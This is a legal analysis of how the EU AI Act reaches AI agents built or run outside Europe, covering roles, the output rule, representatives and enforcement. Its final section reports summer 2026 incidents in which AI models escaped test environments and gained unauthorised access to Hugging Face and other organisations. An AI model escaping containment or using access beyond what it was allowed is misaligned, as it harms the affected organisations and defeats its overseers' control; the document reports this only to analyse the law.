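# The EU AI Act's reach over AI agents built or run outside Europe

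## How the Act reaches companies and agents outside Europe

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It treats AI largely as a product that one company supplies and another uses, and it attaches heavier duties to riskier uses. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended text. The Act binds some companies that have no office in Europe, including companies that build or run AI agents. These agents are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as using software tools, with limited human supervision.

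Suppose a company in California builds an agent for recruiters that reads job applications, ranks the candidates, writes to the best of them and books interviews. The agent runs on servers in California. Whether the Act applies depends on where the company supplies the agent, where the business using it is located, and where its output is used. The company's address and the location of the servers don't settle the question. If the Act does apply, how much the company has to do depends mainly on what the agent is for.

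### Providers, deployers, systems and models

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, even if it is free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In the example, the Californian developer is the provider and a recruitment firm that subscribes to the agent is a deployer. If the developer also uses the agent to fill its own vacancies, it holds both roles.

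It could be unclear who has "authority" over an agent, since it picks many of its own steps, often on the developer's machines. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), authority means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. Technical control is not necessary. The recruitment firm is therefore still a deployer even if it never sees what happens between its instruction and the invitation to interview.

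The Act also distinguishes AI systems from AI models. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model is a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

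None of these definitions mentions agents, but the European Commission's help page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains why the Commission sees no gap. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface, which makes the whole an AI system. The rules for systems and the rules for models then both apply. The Commission writes "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of software, and it calls its views preliminary. One agent can thus be subject to two sets of duties, which the laboratory that trained the model may share with a smaller firm that built the recruiting agent on top of it.

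### Three routes into the Act

Article 2(1) lists who the Act applies to. The list includes importers, distributors and some product manufacturers, but its first three points matter most for foreign agents.

Point (a) covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the Union market, or put AI systems into service in the Union, wherever they are established. A provider places a system or model on the market when it first supplies it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its intended purpose in the Union, either directly to a deployer for first use or for the provider's own use. If the Californian company sells a subscription to a recruitment firm in Milan, it has supplied the agent on the Union market, even if all the code stays in California.

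For models, the European Commission confirms that remote supply counts. Its examples include a cloud service, a download from a public repository, a chatbot on a web page, an app in an app store and an API, which lets one program call another. A model that a company uses only in its internal processes also counts if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affect the rights of people in the Union.

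The examples show how a company may supply a model, but not when a website open to the whole world counts as supplying Europeans. For that, the Commission refers to the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, and to case-by-case assessment. The EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, treats a product offered online as supplied to the EU market if the seller targets end users in the Union. It is not enough that people in a member state can access the website. A sign-up page in German that takes payment in euros would suggest that the seller is targeting users in the Union.

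Some developers may prefer to stay out of Europe altogether. Suppose the laboratory behind the recruiting agent's model supplies the model only to American customers, and one of them builds it into an agent and sells the agent in Europe. The European Commission interprets the Act to mean that the model reaches the Union market together with the agent. The laboratory then counts as the model's provider, unless it has excluded, "in a clear and unequivocal way", the model's distribution and use on the Union market, including its integration into systems meant for that market. If it has, the customer becomes the provider of both the model and the agent.

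The laboratory therefore keeps the duties unless it makes a clear exclusion, which moves them to a firm that may have had no part in training the model and may struggle to document it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

Point (b) covers deployers that are established or located in the Union. It binds the firm in Milan, wherever the agent comes from or runs, but does not bind the firm's Californian supplier.

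Point (c), the output rule, reaches furthest. It covers providers and deployers outside the Union "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", even if no one has sold the software in Europe. If a recruiter in Texas runs the agent and sends its ranking of candidates to a client in Munich, both the recruiter and the developer may come under the Act, depending on what counts as use in the Union.

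The Act defines a provider as someone who places a system on the market or puts it into service, and it defines both of these acts by reference to the Union. On a strict reading, a developer that has done neither is not a provider, so point (c) adds little to point (a) for developers. The European Commission evidently reads the rule more broadly. It discusses third-country providers whose systems are neither on the Union market nor in service there, and it exempts them only where use in the Union is incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised.

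The output rule also covers only AI systems. A laboratory that trained a model does not fall under the Act just because text from that model ends up in Munich; the model must be placed on the Union market. The Commission's example of internal use narrows this gap, because a laboratory that runs its own model to serve customers may have placed it on the market without releasing it to anyone.

### What a company in scope has to do

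A company can be covered by the Act but have few duties under it. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but most other duties depend on what the system does. Four sets of rules matter for agents. The dates below are from the amended Act.

| Rules | Who carries the duties | Start of application |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the new bans on certain sexual imagery |
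| General-purpose models (Articles 53 to 55) | Providers of models | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking the output of systems on the market before August 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Mainly providers, also deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | Mainly providers, also deployers | 2 August 2028 |

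Article 5 bans some practices outright. For agents, the European Commission singles out harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, such as those due to age or disability. Both bans apply whether a system is built to distort someone's behaviour in a seriously harmful way or only has that effect, so a developer's good intentions are no defence. The Commission adds that compliance may require safeguards in the agent's design. The Digital Omnibus extended the list to systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaches these new bans if the system's purpose is to generate such output, or if the output is a foreseeable and reproducible result that the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent.

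The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to high-risk ones. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that fall under the EU laws listed in Annex I and need a third-party assessment before sale. Others have a use listed in Annex III, which, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The recruiting agent falls under employment. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts systems that profile people, and an agent that scores candidates will almost always profile them.

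Once the duties apply, the provider of such an agent must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, meet quality criteria for its training data, affix the CE marking that shows conformity with EU rules, and register the system in an EU database. Systems already on the market before the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a developer that keeps rebuilding its agent may soon lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

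Agents sold for no particular purpose are harder to classify, because high-risk status depends on the intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May 2026, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. Splitting the work among several agents would not avoid high-risk status either, because the draft treats agents and the decision-making system they feed data to as one system, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify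 Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) points out. Under the draft, a Californian company that advertises an assistant for any office task and sells it in Europe could have the same duties as a maker of recruitment software.

Transparency duties are lighter and reach many more agents. Under Article 50(1), providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission expects an agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts to disclose both that it is AI and whom it acts for, although the wording of Article 50(1) requires only the first disclosure. Because providers often cannot know in advance whom their agents will meet, the Commission wants them to build agents that identify themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to encounter a person. The duty does not cover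 exchanges between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person.

An agent may trigger two further rules in Article 50. Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deep fakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

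The duties on models fall on the model's provider, which may not be the company that sells the agent. Model providers must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the Union must also appoint an authorised representative in it. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk, and a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that choice. A firm that adapts someone else's model for its agent does not usually become a model provider. The Commission's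 threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

### Exclusions that matter to foreign agents

Article 2 also excludes some systems and activities from the Act. One exclusion covers testing before release, with limits that matter when an agent acts on the real world. Another covers systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also applies to systems that are not on the market or in service in the Union, if their output is used there exclusively for those purposes. An agent with both military and civilian customers stays in scope for its civilian use.

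The exclusion for science is also narrow. It covers only systems and models, and their output, developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A research agent that its makers also offer as a commercial service would not qualify.

Private individuals who use an agent for personal, non-professional purposes do not have a deployer's duties, but the agent's provider still has its own. The European Commission gives the example of a deep fake on a family Christmas card. The sender does not have to label it, but the provider of the system must still mark the image in a machine-readable way.

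Releasing an agent as free and open-source software gives it only a limited exemption from the Act. Article 2(12) leaves such systems outside the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50, and any agent that writes to people or generates content is likely to fall under Article 50. A separate exemption frees providers of open-source models from having to draw up the technical documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the European Commission would also refuse it to a provider that makes money from the model, for example by charging for commercial use while leaving academic use free.

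## When an agent's output counts as used in the Union

Of the three routes into the Act, the output rule is the hardest to apply to agents. It depends on whether output is "used in the Union", but the Act does not define "used", the Court of Justice has not yet interpreted the phrase, and the Digital Omnibus left it unchanged in *Article 2*. The phrase is easy enough to apply when a bank in Paris reads a score produced by a system abroad, but harder when an agent writes letters, buys things and edits files in several countries during one task.

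### What an agent's output is

Article 3(1), which defines an AI system, lists content, recommendations and decisions only as examples of outputs. An email is plainly content, and a ranking of job applicants is a recommendation. It does not matter whether the output leaves the company. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, finds nothing in the definition that excludes a system used only in-house.

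A purchase or a changed file is a harder case, because an agent usually acts by issuing a command that other software, such as a payment service or a file store, carries out. Under the wording of Article 3(1), the command is probably the output, as a kind of decision, and the completed purchase is its influence on the environment. A provider is unlikely to escape the Act by arguing that other software carried out the command. But the intermediate step makes it harder to determine where the output is used, since an agent may issue a command in Oregon that changes a file in Frankfurt.

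Long tasks make it harder to decide which of an agent's steps count as outputs. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's rules assume, without saying so, that a system has clear boundaries when someone deploys it. An agent planning a holiday for someone in Texas may send dozens of queries to European websites before it writes anything for that person. If every query is an output, and a website "uses" it by answering, almost any agent with access to the web comes under the Act. A court could avoid this by counting only what the agent finally delivers, but that would also exclude an email the agent sends to a person in Europe along the way. It seems better to treat every step as a possible output and limit the Act's reach through the meaning of "used".

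### Who uses the output, and where

The rule does not specify who must use the output. It could be the deployer who runs the agent, a client who relies on the result, or the person who receives the agent's message. In guidelines on prohibited practices that Pistillo quotes, the European Commission interprets the "use" of an AI system broadly, as any use after the system is on the market or in service. That interpretation is about use of the system, so it does not settle who uses the output.

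An agent's output is most clearly used in the Union when someone there receives it and works with it. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, give the examples of a risk score produced in Lagos for an EU lender and a fraud alert generated in Nairobi that an EU operations centre reviews. Pistillo adds the example of a company that runs an in-house research system abroad and shares the results with staff who use them in the EU. Human review does not necessarily change the answer. Okoro and Radeljić point out that people may still use an output when it only informs or supports their decision.

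Okoro and Radeljić also list unresolved situations, including incidental access, secondary use and dashboards shared across a corporate group, and they found little official guidance on them. The European Commission's exemption for incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use helps with accidents, but it does not define ordinary use. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems don't help either, because the Commission confined them to whether a system is high-risk.

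### How the intention requirement moved to a recital

The lawmakers gave their reasons for the rule in recital 22, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose (reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 22* page). In its example, a company in the Union contracts work out to a company abroad, which runs a high-risk system on data from the Union and sends back the output. The system never enters the Union. To prevent companies from avoiding the Act this way, and to protect people in the Union, the recital extends the Act to foreign providers and deployers to the extent that the output "is intended to be used in the Union".

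Article 2(1)(c) does not require that the output be intended for use in the Union. The Commission's 2021 proposal had "is used" in both the article and the recital. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to change both to "intended to be used". The final Act has Parliament's wording in the recital but keeps the Commission's in the article.

Courts use recitals to interpret articles, but not to contradict their wording. One can therefore argue either that the lawmakers considered an intention requirement and rejected it, or that they kept it in the recital to guide interpretation. Lawyers who advise companies have not agreed on this. Hickman and Harper, in *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope*, written shortly before the Act's publication, conclude that intention is irrelevant on a literal reading, though they leave open whether the recital will play a part. The law firm Faegre Drinker,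 in *EU AI Act High Risk Systems European Commission Issues Draft Guidelines*, tells US companies to check whether their outputs "are intended for use in the EU". The Commission's exemption for unforeseeable use falls between these positions, because it depends on what a provider could have expected rather than what it intended.

### Three ways to locate the use

On one reading, an agent's output is used in the Union if the person it affects is located there. Yusifli (2024) comes close to this in *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, which treats foreign employers who use AI "on EU workers" as using it in the EU. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) contains a looser version, in which the Act applies if a system's outcomes affect EU citizens. Citizenship is the wrong criterion, since recital 22 concerns people located in the Union. The location-based reading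 fits the recital's aim of protecting those people, but the drafting history counts against it. The 2021 version of the recital described a system "whose effects impact natural persons located in the Union", and the final version omits those words.

On a literal reading, an agent's output is used in the Union if the person using it is there. This reading stays closest to the text, and it clearly covers a client in Munich who opens a report. It works poorly when someone in Chicago uses the output to make a decision that significantly affects a person in Lyon.

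Benedikt Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, combines several criteria. For work contracted out from the Union, as in recital 22, Bartylla proposes a hypothetical: would it count as placing the system on the Union market if someone supplied it to the recipient of the output? If so, the output is used in the Union. For companies that run a system abroad for their own purposes, Bartylla proposes a test in three steps:

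1. If the system controls a physical environment, its output is used where that environment is.
2. If another EU law already covers the activity and addresses essentially similar risks, the output is used in the Union only when the activity falls within that law's international scope.
3. In the few remaining cases, the output is used where the affected person is.

The other EU law will often be the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the GDPR applies to organisations outside the EU if they handle the personal data of people in the EU while offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour.

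Bartylla gives three reasons for relying on other EU laws. First, their limits reflect compromises that the AI Act was not meant to disturb. EU banking law, for instance, does not cover a relationship with a foreign bank that the customer alone initiated. Second, companies already know these laws, so relying on them makes the output rule more predictable. Third, Article 2(1)(g) extends the Act to affected persons located in the Union, but Parliament's original version covered them only where the system was on the market or in service in the Union. Under that version, a person's location alone could not bring a foreign system under the Act. The final text omits this limit, but Bartylla sees no evidence that the policy changed, and argues that treating output as used in the Union because it affects someone there would undermine that policy.

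The last argument is the weakest, because it relies on the lawmakers not having explained why they removed the limit. The gain in predictability also depends on knowing which other law addresses "essentially similar" risks, and several laws may apply to one decision. Still, Bartylla's test handles more situations than the other readings.

### Four cases

The table applies the readings to four agents whose providers have neither marketed them nor put them into service in the Union. Only the data-centre result under Bartylla's test comes from Bartylla. The other results come from applying the readings, and no court has confirmed them.

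| Case | Affected person | Literal place of use | Bartylla's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US firm's agent ranks applicants for a job in Lyon | In scope for applicants in the Union | Depends on where recruiters use the ranking | Probably in scope |
| An American business's agent negotiates by email with a Spanish hotel | In scope | Arguable | In scope |
| An agent in Singapore produces a result that a second agent passes to a client in Berlin | Depends on whom the result concerns | In scope if the result arrives intact | Unclear for the Singapore firm |
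| An agent runs a data centre abroad that serves Europeans | In scope | Out of scope | Out of scope for control of the building |

In the Lyon case, suppose that the recruiters work in Chicago and choose the winner there. On a literal reading, they use the ranking in Illinois. The affected-person reading brings the firm into scope, but only for applicants who are in the Union, so a candidate applying from Montreal would have less protection than one applying from Marseille. Bartylla mentions a foreign headquarters that evaluates applications for a job in the EU, but Bartylla does not work out the result. EU anti-discrimination law covers hiring for a job in France, which suggests that the Act would too. The GDPR is less certain to apply if the firm has no office in the Union, because a job is not obviously a good or service offered to the applicant. Anti-discrimination law seems the better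 comparison for the Act here, since unfair selection is the main risk of ranking candidates.

In the hotel case, the question is who uses the agent's email. The American business uses it to get a lower price, but the email has no effect until a manager in Spain reads it. Bartylla would look at the affected person, because the main duty involved is the Article 50 duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. The manager is in Spain, so the rule applies. The business that sent the agent would have few duties as a deployer, but the agent's provider would have to build in the disclosure, even if it sells only to Americans. If the provider advertises the agent for booking international travel, it could hardly claim that contact with Europe was unforeseeable.

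For the Singapore case, suppose that the first agent assesses borrowers' creditworthiness, and that a broker in Dubai runs the second agent and supplies a lender in Berlin. The broker's position is the closest to settled in these four cases, because it resembles the example in recital 22, in which a company abroad sends a high-risk system's output to a company in the Union that contracted for the work. The Singapore firm is one step further away. If the second agent forwards the assessment unchanged, the lender uses the first agent's output in Berlin. If the second agent blends it into a new report, the assessment becomes input data, which Article 3(33), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3*, defines as data on the basis of which a system produces its output. The lender then arguably uses only the second agent's output. But a company could exploit that distinction by adding an intermediary,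 the kind of circumvention recital 22 aims to prevent. Bartylla's hypothetical does not settle the matter, because either the broker or the lender could count as the recipient.

Bartylla's physical step doesn't cover everything an agent may do in a data centre. Bartylla accepts that a system regulating the temperature of a server farm may be high-risk as part of critical digital infrastructure, and that its failure could cut off users in Europe, but still places the use where the servers are, because that is where the output regulates the environment. An agent that runs a data centre may also move customers' files or close their accounts, and the physical step doesn't apply to those actions. Where they involve personal data, whether the output is used in the Union would depend on the GDPR's scope. The Act could therefore apply to an agent when it handles customer accounts but not when it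 controls the cooling.

### Objections to a scope based on effects

The output rule governs conduct abroad because of its effects in the EU, an approach known as effects-based scope. Hickman and Harper object that the rule is much broader than the GDPR, which applies to foreign companies whose activities are at least partly aimed at the EU. In their example, a British design company uses an AI image generator to make a logo for a Moroccan customer, who later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. On a literal reading, the design company is then subject to the Act without knowing it.

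Under the literal reading, the designer would owe little beyond measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, because a logo is not a deep fake. There is also a reason to go beyond the GDPR's test. A test that looked only for offers to people in Europe could miss a company in Lagos that scores borrowers for a German bank, because the company offers the borrowers nothing. But the intention requirement in recital 22 would cover the Lagos company and exclude the designer, so the EU can close this gap without adopting the full literal reading.

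The same example raises a problem of fairness, since the customer's move to France triggers the duties. Hickman and Harper note that, on a literal reading, even a contract forbidding use in the EU would not protect the designer. Bartylla considers this worst for providers, who bear most of the consequences of someone else's choice. Bartylla argues that, under the principle of proportionality in Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the rule should not apply to a provider that has done everything reasonable to prevent use in the EU, for example by building warnings into the system. The Commission's exemption for unauthorised use supports a similar limit, though it is not binding.

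Neither limit deals with timing. A provider has to manage risks and design disclosures before release, while a customer may take the output to Europe years later. Defenders of the rule can reply that product law often requires sellers to anticipate foreseeable uses, and that a provider selling worldwide without restrictions can foresee use in Europe. That is a fair answer for a large company, but a small developer may find it cheaper to block European use.

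An agent's output may be used in the EU without any human having chosen to use it there. Bartylla would look for the intention of the deployer or private user, would accept knowledge as sufficient, and doubts that many of them will be unaware that they are using an output in the EU. That seems too optimistic for agents. A business may ask an agent to find the cheapest supplier of bolts and learn only afterwards that it ordered them from a firm in Gdańsk. The business may also be unable to reverse the order. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, warn that agents which place orders or execute transactions may take irreversible actions.

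Leaving an agent free to contact anyone is also a choice, since the business could have limited it to certain countries and the provider could have offered that setting. Foreseeability is therefore a better test for agents than intention. A regulator can examine the limits people set in advance without having to prove what anyone knew about a single email. But contact with Europe is foreseeable for almost any agent with unrestricted access to email and the web, so a court would still need a way to exclude trivial contacts.

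Finally, several states may claim the right to regulate the same act. In the Singapore case, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Germany could each have reasons to regulate the credit assessment. Overlapping laws are common in international business, and a company can usually comply with all of them unless one requires what another forbids. The cost of complying is a more serious concern. Okoro and Radeljić compared South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt and found that existing rules on data protection and finance can help companies prepare for the Act, but not determine whether their output is used in the EU. They call on the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems, to issue guidance for companies in third countries. If other states copied the output rule, European developers would face the same uncertainty abroad.

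EU competition law offers a narrower model. In *Intel v Commission* (C-413/14 P), decided in 2017, the American chipmaker disputed the Commission's power over its agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese computer manufacturer. The Court of Justice applied a "qualified effects" test, under which EU competition law covers conduct abroad if it will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the Union. The Court held that probable effects were enough, and it considered Intel's conduct as a whole instead of each agreement separately.

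A similar test for the output rule would probably exclude the logo and a single email to a hotel. It might include the data centre, if a failure there would directly cut off many users in Europe. The Lyon job is harder to classify, because the competition law test requires substantial effects on a market, and rejecting one applicant barely affects the labour market, however much it matters to the applicant. A court could consider all the agent's rankings for jobs in Europe together, as the Court of Justice considered Intel's conduct as a whole, but a firm that hires one person a year would still fall outside the rule. Article 2 contains no such threshold, so a court would have to derive one from proportionality or international law. The Commission's exemption for incidental and unforeseeable use already excludes some of the same cases, without requiring that the effects be substantial.

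## Representatives, enforcement and agents that escape testing abroad

Even when the Act clearly covers a company in California, EU officials cannot search its offices or seize its servers. Regulators rely instead on a representative in the EU who must answer for the company, and on their control over the EU market.

### The authorised representative

An authorised representative is a person or firm in the Union that has accepted a written mandate to carry out a foreign provider's duties. *Article 22*, on the European Commission's website, requires a provider established in a third country to appoint a representative before making a high-risk system available on the Union market. Like the other high-risk duties, this one does not apply to recruiting agents until December 2027. *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya,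 requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative before placing a model on the Union market, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. This rule has applied since August 2025. Neither article applies to foreign deployers.

The mandate must allow the representative to check the provider's documents, keep them available for ten years, give the authorities the information they need to judge compliance, and cooperate with any action they take. The authorities may contact the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. For a high-risk system, the representative must also provide access to the system's automatic logs if the provider controls them. An agent's logs may be the only record of what it did and in which country.

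A model provider's representative has a harder job, because it must verify that the provider has met all its duties under Article 53 and, for a model with systemic risk, Article 55. In a January 2025 analysis for the law firm Taylor Wessing, Friedl notes that this can require access to a wide range of internal documents.

If a representative considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaching the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the authorities why. The words "has reason to consider" stop a representative from keeping a client by ignoring obvious problems. A provider that loses its representative this way attracts the regulator's attention and has to find a replacement.

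A provider that fails to appoint a representative for a high-risk system risks losing access to the market. Under Article 83, the national authority first orders the provider to correct the failure. If the provider does not, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system or have it recalled or withdrawn. Friedl says the provider could also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, citing Article 99(4)(b). But that provision covers the obligations "of authorised representatives" and does not mention the provider's duty to appoint one. National penalty rules may cover that duty. The rules are clearer for models. The Commission can demand an appointment, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to the same maximum.

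### Systems that may need no representative

Article 22 applies only if the provider makes the system available on the Union market. Suppose the Californian developer sells its recruiting agent only to American recruiters, and one of them sends a ranking to a client in Munich. The output rule may bring the developer under the Act, but the wording of Article 22 does not require it to appoint a representative. The same seems true of a foreign company that puts its own agent into service in the Union only for its own use, because it does not supply the agent to anyone else.

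Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82* page contains the best argument against this reading. According to the recital, it is important that "under all circumstances" a person established in the Union can give the authorities the necessary information about an AI system. The recital also refers to making systems available "in the Union" rather than on the Union market, and at one point it covers AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones.

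That wording could support extending the duty to a company that uses its own agent in the Union. It helps less with the Munich ranking, because the recital still links the appointment to making the system available in the Union. A court would have to add a trigger found in neither text, so the gap looks real. The GDPR avoids a similar gap by tying the duty to appoint a representative directly to its rule on foreign companies.

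Without a representative, a German authority would have to write to California or question the client in Munich. If the agent's underlying model is on the EU market, that model's representative could answer questions about the model, but has no mandate to answer for the recruiting agent.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, through the AI Office. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence. The AI Office can first demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 it can request that the provider comply with its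 duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The amended Article 101 also applies the 3% maximum to ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for those breaches.

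The AI Office can use most of these powers from Brussels, but their effect depends on how much the company wants European customers. A recall removes a model from the EU market but does not stop its developer from running it in California. A company with no sales or assets in Europe could ignore a fine unless a foreign court agreed to enforce it.

The AI Office and national authorities divide the supervision of agents, as distinct from models. The amended Article 75, in the text Osborne Clarke reproduces, gives the AI Office exclusive authority over providers of systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model, with some exceptions. The Office also has exclusive authority over providers of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other agents.

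| Agent | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| A laboratory's recruiting agent, built on its own model | AI Office |
| A small firm's recruiting agent, built on another company's model | National authority |
| An agent integrated into a very large online platform | AI Office |
| A laboratory's agent for running critical infrastructure, built on its own model | National authority |
| A bank's agent for credit decisions | Usually the national authority |

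National authorities still supervise a deployer unless it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. If a firm in Milan subscribes to a recruiting agent that a small Californian company built on another laboratory's model, national authorities supervise the firm and the Californian company, while the AI Office supervises the laboratory. A national authority that cannot get the information it needs about the model can ask the AI Office for it. The Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days.

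Under Articles 75a to 75c, the AI Office can order companies whose agents it supervises directly to explain their systems and preserve data. It can also inspect them remotely or on site, make their commitments binding, and impose daily penalties if they refuse to cooperate. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices, and 3% or €15 million for most other breaches. Small companies face the lower of the two figures, but Article 101 has no such reduction for small model providers.

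National authorities can also act against a foreign provider. When an authority finds that a system poses a risk and breaches the Act, it gives the provider at most 15 working days to correct the problem. If the provider misses the deadline, the authority can ban the system from its national market or have it withdrawn. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, the measure is deemed justified, and authorities in the other member states must also take appropriate restrictive measures.

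Staffing may limit how often the AI Office uses its powers. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was adding 38 people to the office as enforcement began. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

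In August 2026 the Commission sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 AI providers, a step that takes fewer people than evaluating models. According to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission asked how providers secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said such requests were necessary but not enough to enforce the Act.

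### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

Whether the Act applies depends partly on which of these models were already on the EU market. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the OpenAI models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report, lists the Anthropic models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. This implies that the companies had released GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but neither source establishes when any of them became available in the EU. The Commission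 would have to determine that for each model.

### Whether the testing exclusion applies

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

In Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes at length, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escapes during development.

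The second point is convincing, because a company whose agent escapes has neither supplied it to anyone nor put it to its intended use in the Union. The first point is too broad, because Article 2(8) excludes testing only before release. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the Union market in July, a later test of that model did not take place before its release. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a different product, since it had switched off some safeguards that customers get. But removing safeguards does not obviously create a new model, and the duties at issue apply to models.

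An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory, and that the Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want to act, but the official's test does not appear in Article 2(8). The exclusion depends on what the company was doing and when, not on the consequences. Affecting the market is also not the same as placing a model on it. The official's position is strongest for models that were already on sale, because their providers had duties to assess risks and secure the models. For an unreleased model, the official has to show how an accident could create duties the company did not previously have.

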